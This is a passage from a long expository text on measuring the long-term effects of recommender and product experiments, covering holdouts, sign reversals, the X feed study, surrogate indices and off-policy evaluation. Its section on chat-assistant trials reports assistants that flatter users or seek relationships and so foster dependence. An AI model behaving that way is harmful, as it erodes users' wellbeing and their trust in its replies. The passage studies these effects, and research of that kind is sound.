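If a firm only wants to know whether to launch the new page, it needs the total effect, and a plain persistent arm already includes all three parts. Separating them matters if the firm wants to know whether the policy changes people, or if it expects to replace its recommender. A new recommender may discard what the old one had learned about users, while the users keep whatever they have learned themselves.

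### How many people, and for how long

The smallest effect that an experiment can reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between users and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. If one group contains 1% of users and the other contains everyone else, the precision depends almost entirely on the smaller one. It makes little difference to precision whether the 1% is on the new policy or the old one, but it makes a large difference to who bears the risk if the new policy is bad.

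A very large holdout can still give an imprecise estimate if the outcome is hard to collect. Facebook's group without advertisements contained 14.5 million people, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed survey answers, and 13,449 of those people completed the survey. Together with 39,717 answers from other users, these let them detect a difference of $3.18 a month in how much people valued Facebook, about 10% of the typical valuation. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many answers. Anyone who plans to measure tastes or wellbeing directly should therefore base the size of the holdout on the expected number of replies.

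A firm that can spare only a limited number of users has to choose between a large, short experiment and a small, long one. The table below divides the same 104,000 user-weeks of always D in three ways and compares the final week of each with the logging policy. The true long-run difference between the two policies is 0.137.

| Users on always D | Weeks | Difference in the final week | Standard error |
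|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | 2 | −0.236 | 0.002 |
| 8,000 | 13 | 0.105 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 | 52 | 0.137 | 0.011 |

The shortest experiment gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate has the wrong sign. The longest experiment is the best guide to a permanent launch, even though its standard error is six times as large. Real effects are usually much smaller relative to the variation between users than in this example, so 2,000 people would rarely be enough. Pandora's experiment had about 1.8 million listeners in each 1% arm and found that one more advertisement an hour reduced listening by about 2%.

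Some bias can be worth accepting in exchange for greater precision. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, argue that evaluators should choose the trade-off that leads to the best decisions. They also find that a lenient standard for launching changes works well while a system is far from its best, and that a stricter one works better as it matures. A mature product has mostly small improvements left to find, so its experiments need to be precise. For the same reason, its longest holdouts can probably be reserved for the few changes likely to affect users' habits.

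The right duration depends on how fast users change, which the firm often learns only from the experiment. Participants in a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe offered a rule of thumb that, on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to have half its long-run effect on daily active users. If the remaining gap halves each month, the effect reaches seven-eighths of its long-run size after three months and 98% after six. A subscription service may need a longer holdout, because a dissatisfied customer might not act until the next renewal. The effects that Goli and colleagues measured at Pandora took more than a year to level off.

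### How a holdout becomes contaminated

The most common source of contamination is probably a shared model. Suppose the 1% of users on always D have become neutral, and the firm now lets its recommender show them whichever item has the higher click rate. If the recommender learns from everybody's data, it estimates a click rate of 0.177 for documentaries, because most documentary showings come from habituated users on the logging policy. It therefore moves the group back to sensational clips. If it had learned only from this group's data, it would have estimated a rate of 0.60 and kept showing documentaries.

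When each arm's model is trained separately, a model that learns from 1% of users has far less data than it would have after a full launch, so it may recommend badly and make the new policy look worse than it is. Sigerson and colleagues warn that trying to separate the data can create differences between the experiment and the eventual launch. A reasonable compromise is to train each arm's model on an equally large random sample of its own users, and also to compare the small control group with the full-scale product. The second comparison shows how much the lack of data matters under the old policy, and gives some idea of its effect under the new one.

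Users can also affect one another, which is as much a problem for a small holdout as for a log. In a 1% holdout, about 99% of a user's friends are on the old policy, however long the experiment runs. Hohnhold and colleagues add that experiments on users can't capture how advertisers or publishers respond to a change.

The firm can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or groups of friends to one policy. But people in the same town tend to behave alike, so each additional person provides less information. If every town has 100 participants and outcomes within a town have a correlation of 0.02, the experiment needs about three times as many people to match the precision of assigning people individually. It also needs enough towns that a local event can't affect a large part of one arm.

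People can leave their assigned group without knowing it when they delete a cookie, because the experiment treats them as new users and assigns them again, usually to a different group. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists unstable cookies among the problems identified at Microsoft. Suppose 5% of the cookies in the always-D group disappear each week and cookies from people on the logging policy replace them. The group's click rate then levels off at 0.503 instead of 0.60, and its advantage over the logging policy falls from 0.137 to 0.040. Analyzing only the cookies that survive doesn't solve the problem if people who keep their cookies differ from those who delete them. Assignment by account is better, although people can still have two accounts or share one.

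Departures from the service are more serious, because the treatment may cause them. Suppose 10% of habituated users on always D leave each week and nobody on the logging policy does. A third of the group eventually leaves. Those who remain are all neutral, with a click rate of 0.60, so an analysis of active users shows a gain of 0.137 clicks a week. If we count everyone originally assigned and give those who left zero clicks, the average is 0.40, a loss of 0.063 clicks a week. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend using zeros where a missing value can reasonably mean zero, as with clicks, time spent or money. A missing satisfaction score can't be treated as zero, so for outcomes like that the firm should try to survey people who have left.

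### Cost and the people in the group

Engineers have to keep an old or alternative version working for as long as a holdout lasts. The workshop participants whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted said that firms tend to reserve long-term holdouts for their most important changes, partly because of this burden and partly because some people get a worse product. The participants still agreed that running at least a few was often worthwhile.

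A loss that is small on average across all users can still matter to the people who bear it. If the firm tests always D on 1% of existing users, each of them is about 0.9 clicks behind after six weeks, before the policy starts to recover the loss. If it launches always D to everyone else and keeps 1% on the logging policy for a year, each person held back loses 4.8 clicks, or only 0.05 clicks per person when averaged over all users.

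A long-term holdout is easier to defend when nobody knows which policy is better, because either group could turn out to have the better one and a random draw is a fair way to decide who gets which. The defence is weaker when the firm already has good reason to think that one version is worse. Facebook, for example, gave a random group a feed with fewer of its usual protections against low-quality content, including clickbait, and was still measuring the effects two years later. Such an experiment can show that the protections are worthwhile, but people in that group spend the time with a feed that the firm's staff had tried to improve on.

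Rotating people out of the group would cut short the long histories the holdout exists to create, although it would share the burden more evenly. The firm can instead keep the group small, still give it security and safety fixes, and decide beforehand what evidence of harm would end the holdout early. Microsoft stopped its Mail button test midway, even though clicks were up, because Sadeghi and colleagues believed the change was confusing people. Ending a holdout doesn't immediately undo its effects. In the worked example, someone habituated in a group that sees only sensational clips needs five weeks of documentaries on average to return to neutral.

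## Reading the results of long experiments

A long experiment produces a measured difference between two groups for each day or week. This difference may stay the same, fade, grow or change sign over time, and part of it may remain after the treatment ends. It can move even when the users on the new policy are not changing, and it can stay constant while users are changing.

### What the shape of an effect reveals

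The table shows four comparisons from the worked example. Each effect is the first policy's clicks per user per week minus the second policy's. New users arrive neutral.

| Pattern | Comparison | First week | Long run | Who changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Always S against the logging policy, existing users | +0.037 | +0.037 | The last neutral users on always S become habituated |
| Fading | 90% documentaries against always S, new users | +0.090 | +0.026 | Users in both groups become habituated, but only the first group's clicks show it |
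| Growing | Always D against the logging policy, new users | +0.090 | +0.137 | Users on the logging policy become habituated |
| Reversing | Always D against the logging policy, existing users | −0.329 | +0.137 | Users on always D return to neutral |

In the first row, always S has a steady advantage while its last few documentary fans lose their taste for documentaries. Clicks on sensational clips can't reveal that change. In the third row, the effect grows by half because the comparison group's click rate falls from 0.51 to 0.463, while users on the new policy don't change. An analyst therefore needs to look at each group's results as well as the difference between them, and to show both groups some of the same items from time to time.

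Real effects also change over time for reasons unrelated to users' tastes. Sigerson and colleagues list the seasons, the novelty of a new feature, people doing sooner what they would have done anyway, and a service running out of good items to show. Their examples include a badging feature at Pinterest that raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after it started but by only 2.5% later. At YouTube, more varied recommendations on the home page increased the number of people who watched something each day, and the effect kept growing during a test of more than four months. Most of the experts they consulted thought that effects commonly change size after the first few days, but they disagreed about how often this would alter a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data.

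### Four effects that changed sign

Few reversals have been published. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with 18 people from industry and research, reports two, at Facebook and YouTube. Sigerson and colleagues add a third, involving Facebook's notifications. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes the fourth, from an experiment in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave a random group of users deliberately worse results.

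| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
| Facebook removes quality terms from some users' feeds | Impressions are up by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time has recovered and is higher after three months |
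| Bing shows worse search results | Sessions per user rise for three days | Sessions per user fall, significantly so after almost two weeks |

The second row is the group of Facebook users mentioned earlier, whose feed had fewer protections against low-quality content. Quality terms are the parts of the ranking formula that use a post's estimated quality to decide how prominently it appears. Disabling the terms aimed at clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest impact. Someone reading the results after a month would have concluded that these protections reduced activity on Facebook, but after two years that they increased it.

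The first three cases fit a simple account: a service can get more activity out of people for a while by pushing harder, until they learn that it isn't worth their time. But activity totals can't confirm this account, and the evidence is thin. The one-month Facebook figure comes from an internal document. Cunningham and colleagues cite a book for the two-year result but don't give its size. The YouTube figures come from a quotation in another book. Sigerson and colleagues give the direction of the notification effects but not their size. Facebook's main feed probably also changed over those two years, in which case the two Facebook results compare different pairs of systems.

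The Bing experiment is much better documented. For 47 days in early 2011, about half of 2.2 million users received results from an older, less accurate ranking program. For example, a search for "yahoo email" returned Yahoo's home page first instead of its email page. On the first day, users of the older program averaged 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the other group, because they had to rephrase their searches. Their number of sessions per user also rose at first, so the worse program would have looked better on both measures in a three-day test.

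The average loss was small. Users with worse results were active on 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for the others, and were no quicker to stop using the search engine. But many users never saw a bad result, because the top few links were often unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore also studied 5,134 people who first saw a badly degraded result after the third week, and compared them with 5,287 people from the other group who had made queries from the same list. Sessions dropped by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% at the worst point.

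These people also tried more queries for about a week, and then fewer. The share of searches for a site they already had in mind, such as "facebook", rose from 42% to 52%. They seem to have kept using Bing for easy tasks after losing confidence in it for hard ones. Their click rate fell at first. It then recovered to roughly the other group's level because easy searches are more likely to end in a click, so anyone monitoring only click rates would have thought the problem had gone away.

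### How rare are reversals?

Sigerson and colleagues, however, report that most of the experts at their 2026 workshop did not consider sign reversals common. The 26 participants, from 15 platforms and four universities, spent eight hours discussing and revising propositions that the organizers had drafted from published evidence and their own experience. The organizers then refined the wording with them. Participants thought reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make more interesting papers. They named three exceptions: changes to the quality or relevance of content, games that raise revenue by methods that drive players away, and certain price tests. All four cases in the table fall under the first exception.

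Netflix's comparison of short and long results, covered in the next section, supports the participants' view. So does a 2012 paper by Microsoft's experimenters, who could not find a single experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. But requiring both results to be significant is a demanding standard. Suppose a change truly raises a metric by two standard errors at first and later lowers it by two. Each result has about a 52% chance of being significant. If the errors are independent, both will be significant only 27% of the time, so a search like Microsoft's would miss 73% of such reversals.

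Even if effects rarely change sign over time, a large platform can have many reversals. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. If one effect in a hundred eventually changed sign, each of these platforms would have at least a hundred reversals a year.

The participants cautioned that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop, because long experiments are expensive. They also cautioned that the existing long experiments are an unusual selection. Teams tend to stop ordinary experiments early if the effect is very large in either direction, and are especially likely to stop ones that look bad.

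This selection would hide the reversal in the worked example. After two weeks, always D is 0.24 clicks a week behind the logging policy, and a sensible team would stop the test. The effect of always D would have turned positive once users had spent six weeks on it. The team would presumably let a test of always S continue, since always S is ahead from the first week on. If the firm then searched its records for reversals, it would find none.

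The choice of outcome is a further limitation. The workshop dealt mainly with business measures such as daily users, time spent and revenue. Even if a complete catalogue of effects on activity showed no reversals, as with always S, we still wouldn't know whether the policies had changed what people like.

The participants are probably right that, for an ordinary product change, the sign of the early effect on activity is a good guide to the sign of the later effect. But they expect exceptions when a policy permanently changes the quality of what people see, so this is less reassuring for anyone evaluating such a policy.

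### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The result of a long experiment also depends on which policy its users had before it began. The 2023 experiment on X is an unusually good example because it tested switching between two feeds in both directions. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow.

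Gauthier and colleagues recruited active users in the United States through the survey company YouGov, without X's involvement. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for some chronological-feed users and one that switched it off for some algorithmic-feed users.

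The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
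| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had an estimated effect of 0.02, with a standard error of about the same size. The experiment was large enough to rule out a full reversal, which would have given an estimate near −0.12. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

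The content of the feeds explains part of this. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, but those who switched away from it did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

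The algorithm helped determine which accounts people followed, so it can still affect what they see in a chronological feed, which consists of posts from those accounts. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts after switching back than those who never switched. The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from the small group who ran the browser extension at the end.

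No group in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the evidence that its effects persist comes from combining results for different people. Users had also originally chosen their own feeds, and those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could account for some of it. The direction of the political shift is also specific to X in 2023, and a different algorithm could shift opinion in another direction or not at all.

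### What a removal test measures

An earlier and larger study had suggested that feed algorithms have no political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues report that this study found no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the change was large enough to reduce time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, and to increase the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% and 20%, respectively.

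The Meta study only switched the algorithm off, so its result matches the half of the X experiment that did the same, but provides no information about the effect of switching it on. Meta's algorithms may have had no political effect, or they may have had one that three months without them did not undo. Studying people who had never used the algorithmic feeds would have been a better way to distinguish these possibilities, but such people would have been hard to find in 2020.

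The worked example shows how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose only 2% of habituated users return to neutral in a week of documentaries, instead of the earlier 20%. We take neutral users who have only ever seen documentaries, switch some of them to always S for seven weeks, and then show everyone a documentary. The click rate is 0.60 among those who stayed on documentaries and 0.14 among those who switched, so always S lowered the rate by 0.46. If we instead start with users whom always S has fully habituated and switch some of them to documentaries for seven weeks, the click rate is 0.17 among those who switched and 0.10 among those who stayed, a difference of only 0.07.

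Both experiments are correct, but an analyst who used the second to estimate the damage always S had done to its users would understate it by a factor of nearly seven. If habituation were irreversible, the second experiment would show no effect. Removing a policy from people it has already shaped measures the effect of removal on them over the length of the test, which is the right quantity for deciding whether to remove the policy now. To learn what the policy did to its users, the firm has to start with people who have not yet been exposed to it, as Facebook does when it assigns new accounts to its group without advertisements.

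### Trials of chat assistants

The same distinction matters for chat assistants, because people who don't use one are getting harder to find. Several randomized trials have followed users for two to four weeks. Most assign people to an assistant, and one takes assistants away.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or the time of year could have caused either change.

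People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may well talk for longer. The random assignment lets researchers compare kinds of conversation, but it can't show whether heavy use causes loneliness.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, provide better evidence of change over time. They altered a language model's internal activity to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behaviour, such as using humour or claiming to have feelings. They then assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of short weekday conversations. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking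 versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. People's sadness at the end of their conversations increased over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, which also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. This suggests that the effect takes repeated exposure, although Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random. A developer who followed only the engagement ratings would have seen a fading effect and might have assumed that users were losing interest.

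Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Over three weeks, people with the flattering assistant became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). The shift towards asking the assistant appeared early and remained for all three weeks, but these people were still using it, so the result doesn't show whether the shift would last after they stopped.

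Some trials find no overall change. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more, but the trial did not randomize that perception. The participants had not sought out a companion chatbot, and people who do may respond differently.

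In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and met more people in person. Some said they asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an assistant. Two weeks after everyone regained access, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

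The trial is one of the few to find an effect that outlasts the treatment, but the interpretation is uncertain. The two-week group said they were still using AI less than the others, so the treatment may not have fully ended, although usage records from the participants who shared them showed no clear difference. Dropout was also uneven. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the survey at the end of the intervention, and more had left by the follow-up.

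In Zhao and colleagues' trial of a two-week break from ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among people who had been using it for longer, while hours of daily use made no difference. We would expect this if years of use gradually changed how people seek help. But early adopters probably differ from later ones in other ways, and the trial didn't assign starting dates. It also measured the effect of stopping, which may differ from how much lonelier ChatGPT had made its users, if it had. That original effect would be larger than the measured one if two weeks is too short to rebuild habits of asking other people, or smaller if the break itself prompted people to seek company.

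Evidence over longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Only 37% replied, and a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. The paper links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower wellbeing, but a year of worsening wellbeing could also lead someone to rely on a chatbot more.

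To separate lasting change from the effects of current use, a trial could give new users different assistants for several months and then move everyone to the same one, which must start without any memory of earlier conversations. If the groups still differed in what they asked for, whom they turned to for advice or how they judged the same replies, the earlier assistants would be the likely cause.

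## Using short-term measures for delayed outcomes

Experiments that measure long-term outcomes are slow and costly, so firms base most launch decisions on surrogates, which are short-term measures that they hope will predict the outcome they care about. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. However, a treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome, and a policy that changes its users can do this in several ways.

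### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. Their method uses two datasets. One comes from a short experiment and records each person's treatment and short-term measures, but not the long-term outcome. The other, usually older, records the same measures and the outcome, but not the treatment. The analyst:

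1. uses the older data to fit the expected long-term outcome Y, given the short-term measures s and any facts x that predate the treatment, which gives μ(s, x) = E[Y | s, x];
2. calculates μ(s, x), the surrogate index, for each person in the experiment;
3. subtracts the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

Suppose a subscription service tests a new home page for two weeks. In its older records, each extra active day over two weeks is associated with a renewal rate 2 percentage points higher, and each complaint is associated with a rate 5 points lower. The new page adds 0.5 active days and 0.1 complaints per user. An index that weights the two measures by these associations predicts that the renewal rate will rise by 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points. Without the index, the team would have to decide how to weigh complaints against active days.

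The calculation gives the true long-term effect under three assumptions. First, treatment is random, or as good as random among people with the same recorded facts. Second, the whole effect passes through the short-term measures (the surrogacy assumption), so among people with the same measures and facts, knowing who was treated doesn't help predict the outcome. Third, the measures predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

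They also derive the error when an assumption fails. Take a randomized experiment that treats a share p of people, and ignore the facts x. Let ρ(s) be the share treated among people with measures s, and let μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) be the average outcomes of treated and untreated people with those measures. If only surrogacy fails, the true effect minus the estimate is

E{[μ₁(s) − μ₀(s)] × ρ(s) × (1 − ρ(s))} / [p × (1 − p)].

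If μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) never differ by more than c, the true effect is within c of the estimate. The analyst has to justify this bound with evidence or reasoning from outside the data, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, which had followed participants for nine years. They used data on 5,445 people in Riverside as the short experiment and on 13,725 people in three other places as the older dataset. Over those nine years, the programme raised Riverside's average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

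| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The early effect was nearly twice the nine-year one because the effect faded over time. With six quarters of data, the index accounted for the fading almost perfectly. With one quarter, its estimate was much too low, and only the nine-year results could show that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that researchers have checked against long-term outcomes for a given kind of programme.

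### When the policy changes its users

Random assignment secures the first assumption whatever a policy does to its users. Induced shift undermines the other two.

The most basic problem is that a new recommender keeps running after the test ends. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change violates surrogacy by definition, since it goes on affecting people after the firm has taken its short-term measurements. Suppose the service in the worked example tests always D and always S for two weeks and can measure every user's taste perfectly at the end. By then, 40% of the D group is neutral, compared with 3% of the S group. The service now uses its old log to predict clicks in the thirteenth week from taste. But the logging policy kept running throughout that log, and under it an early difference in taste almost disappears within ten weeks. The index puts always D ahead by 0.0006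 clicks a week, when its true lead is 0.068, because it correctly estimates the effect of something else, two weeks of each policy followed by a return to the old one.

Taste can also change without affecting the short-term measures. Suppose the service finds a milder kind of clip that gets the same click rate as S, 0.5, but doesn't habituate anyone. It shows neutral newcomers either S or the milder clips for two weeks, then moves everyone to documentaries. Both groups click equally often during the test, so any index built from clicks predicts the same future for both. But in the following week, the group that saw the milder clips clicks on 60% of documentaries, while the group that saw S clicks on 34.5%. Neither treatment continues after the test, so the whole error comes from not measuring taste.

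Comparability fails when the older data come from users whom the old policy shaped. In the log, the click rate on a second consecutive documentary is 0.323 after a click on the first and 0.213 otherwise. If the service applies these rates to neutral newcomers, 60% of whom click on their first documentary, it predicts a click rate of 0.279 for the following week. The true rate is 0.60. A long-standing user who skips a documentary has probably lost interest in documentaries, but a newcomer who skips one probably hasn't.

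The simplest surrogate is an autosurrogate, which is the short-term value of the same metric we want to measure in the long term, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. It needs no older dataset. In the worked example, two-week clicks favour always S, as in the short live test, and multiplying them by a positive conversion factor cannot correct the sign of the difference.

The weekly figures are more useful than their total. The click rate on documentaries rises from 0.134 to 0.228 to 0.302 over three weeks of always D, while always S stays at 0.50. Users are still changing in the direction that favours documentaries. Extrapolating the rise, as one would extrapolate a user-learning curve from a long-term holdout, gives the correct long-run level of 0.60.

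This extrapolation magnifies chance errors. With 10,000 users on always D, the estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.19, which is too imprecise to show whether always D will overtake always S. With a million users, the standard error is about 0.02. A rising response is therefore a good reason to extend a test, and it may be enough to choose a policy if the test is very large.

### Combining logs with short-term measures

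The surrogate index makes no use of which items people saw. Standard off-policy evaluation uses the items but ignores short-term measures, so it gets very noisy when the long-term outcome is noisy. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two. They start with a log that records the facts x about a user, the item a, the short-term measures s and the long-term reward r. They divide the expected long-term reward into

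E[r | x, a, s] = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s),

where g is the part that the short-term measures predict, and h is whatever still depends on the item. The surrogacy assumption amounts to setting h to zero. Saito and colleagues keep it, and estimate it with a fitted model ĥ. Their estimate for a target policy π is

(1/n) × Σᵢ {w(xᵢ, sᵢ) × [rᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ)] + ĥ(xᵢ, π)}.

Here ĥ(x, π) is the model's average prediction over the items π would show. The importance weight w(x, s) applies to short-term measures instead of items, and equals the probability of measures s under the target policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. To calculate it, the evaluator predicts from x and s which item a user saw, then averages the ordinary weights over those predictions.

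In one week of the worked example's log, 390 of the 13,440 clicks were on documentaries. The ordinary weight for always D is 10 for a documentary and zero for a sensational clip, so the average weight of a click is 10 × 390 / 13,440, or 0.29. By the same calculation, a week without a click has an average weight of 1.61. Using these averages instead of the ordinary weights lowers the largest weight from 10 to 1.61 and lets the estimator use every entry instead of a tenth of them.

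The estimator is unbiased if surrogacy holds. It is also unbiased if ĥ correctly predicts the difference in long-term reward between any two items for users with the same short-term measures, even if every prediction is too high, or every prediction too low, by the same amount.

In simulations with 30 items and a moderate violation of surrogacy, the method's mean squared error was 36% lower than the doubly robust estimator's with 200 records, and 71% lower than the surrogate approach's with 1,000 records. Saito and colleagues then used a three-week live test of three recommendation policies on a music-streaming service with about four million users. They predicted third-week streams from earlier logs and first-week measures such as clicks, likes and streams. Their method had the smallest error for all three policies, 8% to 13% lower than that of the doubly robust estimator, which came second.

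This is decent evidence that short-term measures reduce noise, but three weeks is short for a long-term outcome. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that the method still assumes comparability. The value they define is also limited to the expected long-term reward of one choice, and in the worked example's log, the logging policy makes all the later choices. Even a perfect estimate for always D would therefore be 0.464 clicks in the thirteenth week, because one documentary has almost no effect twelve weeks later, while users who had seen only documentaries would average 0.568. The method doesn't need the short-term measures to capture everything, but it can't use a log of single choices to evaluate a policy that keeps running.

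*A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for cases where the long-term reward has arrived for only some users. The method uses clicks and similar measures to estimate the missing rewards, then corrects the result with the rewards that have arrived. The paper uses it to train policies as well as to evaluate them. The correction requires that, among users with the same recorded facts, the chance that a reward has arrived doesn't depend on its value. Purchases would violate this if eager buyers also buy sooner.

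### What Netflix's 200 tests show

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report the best-known test of the surrogate index on real experiments in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used 200 Netflix tests of personalization algorithms, covering 1,098 new versions, to check whether 14 days of data would have led to the same launch decisions as 63 days. The long-term outcome was a user's average daily value of a metric over the 63 days. The index was a linear combination of the same metric's first 14 daily values, so it was a weighted autosurrogate. They fitted the weights in two ways, using either the same users' behaviour before the test or data from a similar test.

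The rule was to launch a version if its estimated effect was positive and statistically significant. The two-week and two-month decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that qualified on the index, 79% also qualified after two months (precision). The index identified 65% of all the versions that qualified after two months (recall). None of the versions that qualified on the index had a significantly negative two-month effect.

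The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that never launched anything would agree about 90% of the time. Most versions don't qualify for launch on either measure. Precision and recall at these levels fit 95% agreement only if about one version in ten qualified after two months. Out of 1,000 versions, roughly 96 would qualify. The index would correctly select 62 of them, miss 34 and wrongly select 17 others, for 51 disagreements.

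Shorter tests may be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good versions, because a firm can run more of them. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 53% more two-week tests would make up for the missed launches, while shorter tests could raise a firm's testing capacity by up to 300%. The calculation assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the current ones and that their effects are additive.

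Agreement on launch decisions is a much weaker standard than an unbiased estimate of the effect. A surrogate that always predicted a tenth of the true effect, with a standard error also a tenth as large, would lead to the same launches as a perfect one, but it would badly mislead a firm deciding whether a gain was worth its cost. At Netflix, the index's errors averaged close to zero across the tests, which rules out a consistent tendency to predict too much or too little. Errors in single tests could still be large, and very large ones were more common than in a normal distribution. The 14-day and 63-day measurements also overlap. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so any chance imbalance between the groups in those days pushes both estimates the same way.

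A 63-day average can also be wrong about the long run. If the service in the worked example fitted a similar index to its old log, the index would predict from two weeks of data that always D gets 0.07 fewer clicks a week than always S over nine weeks. The true difference is 0.12 fewer. Always D is worse than always S on both figures, so this test would count as an agreement, even though always D is 2.87 clicks per user ahead after a year.

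*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked a surrogate index against revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. The paper also used the index to choose whom to target, but Sigerson and colleagues note that its comparison of index-based targeting with targeting based on true outcomes had little statistical power.

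### Learning the relation from people or from experiments

The industry experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together broadly agreed that a single autosurrogate is often hard to beat. They were mostly judging by consistent decisions, so the finding doesn't mean that autosurrogates give accurate effect sizes. They expected autosurrogates to do poorly in four situations:

- the outcome has no short-term version, such as monthly activity in a one-week test;
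- the outcome is rare, such as a travel booking;
- engagement and revenue pull in opposite directions in the short term;
- the change is radical or the product is new.

Replacing nine-tenths of a feed, as always D does, surely belongs in the last group.

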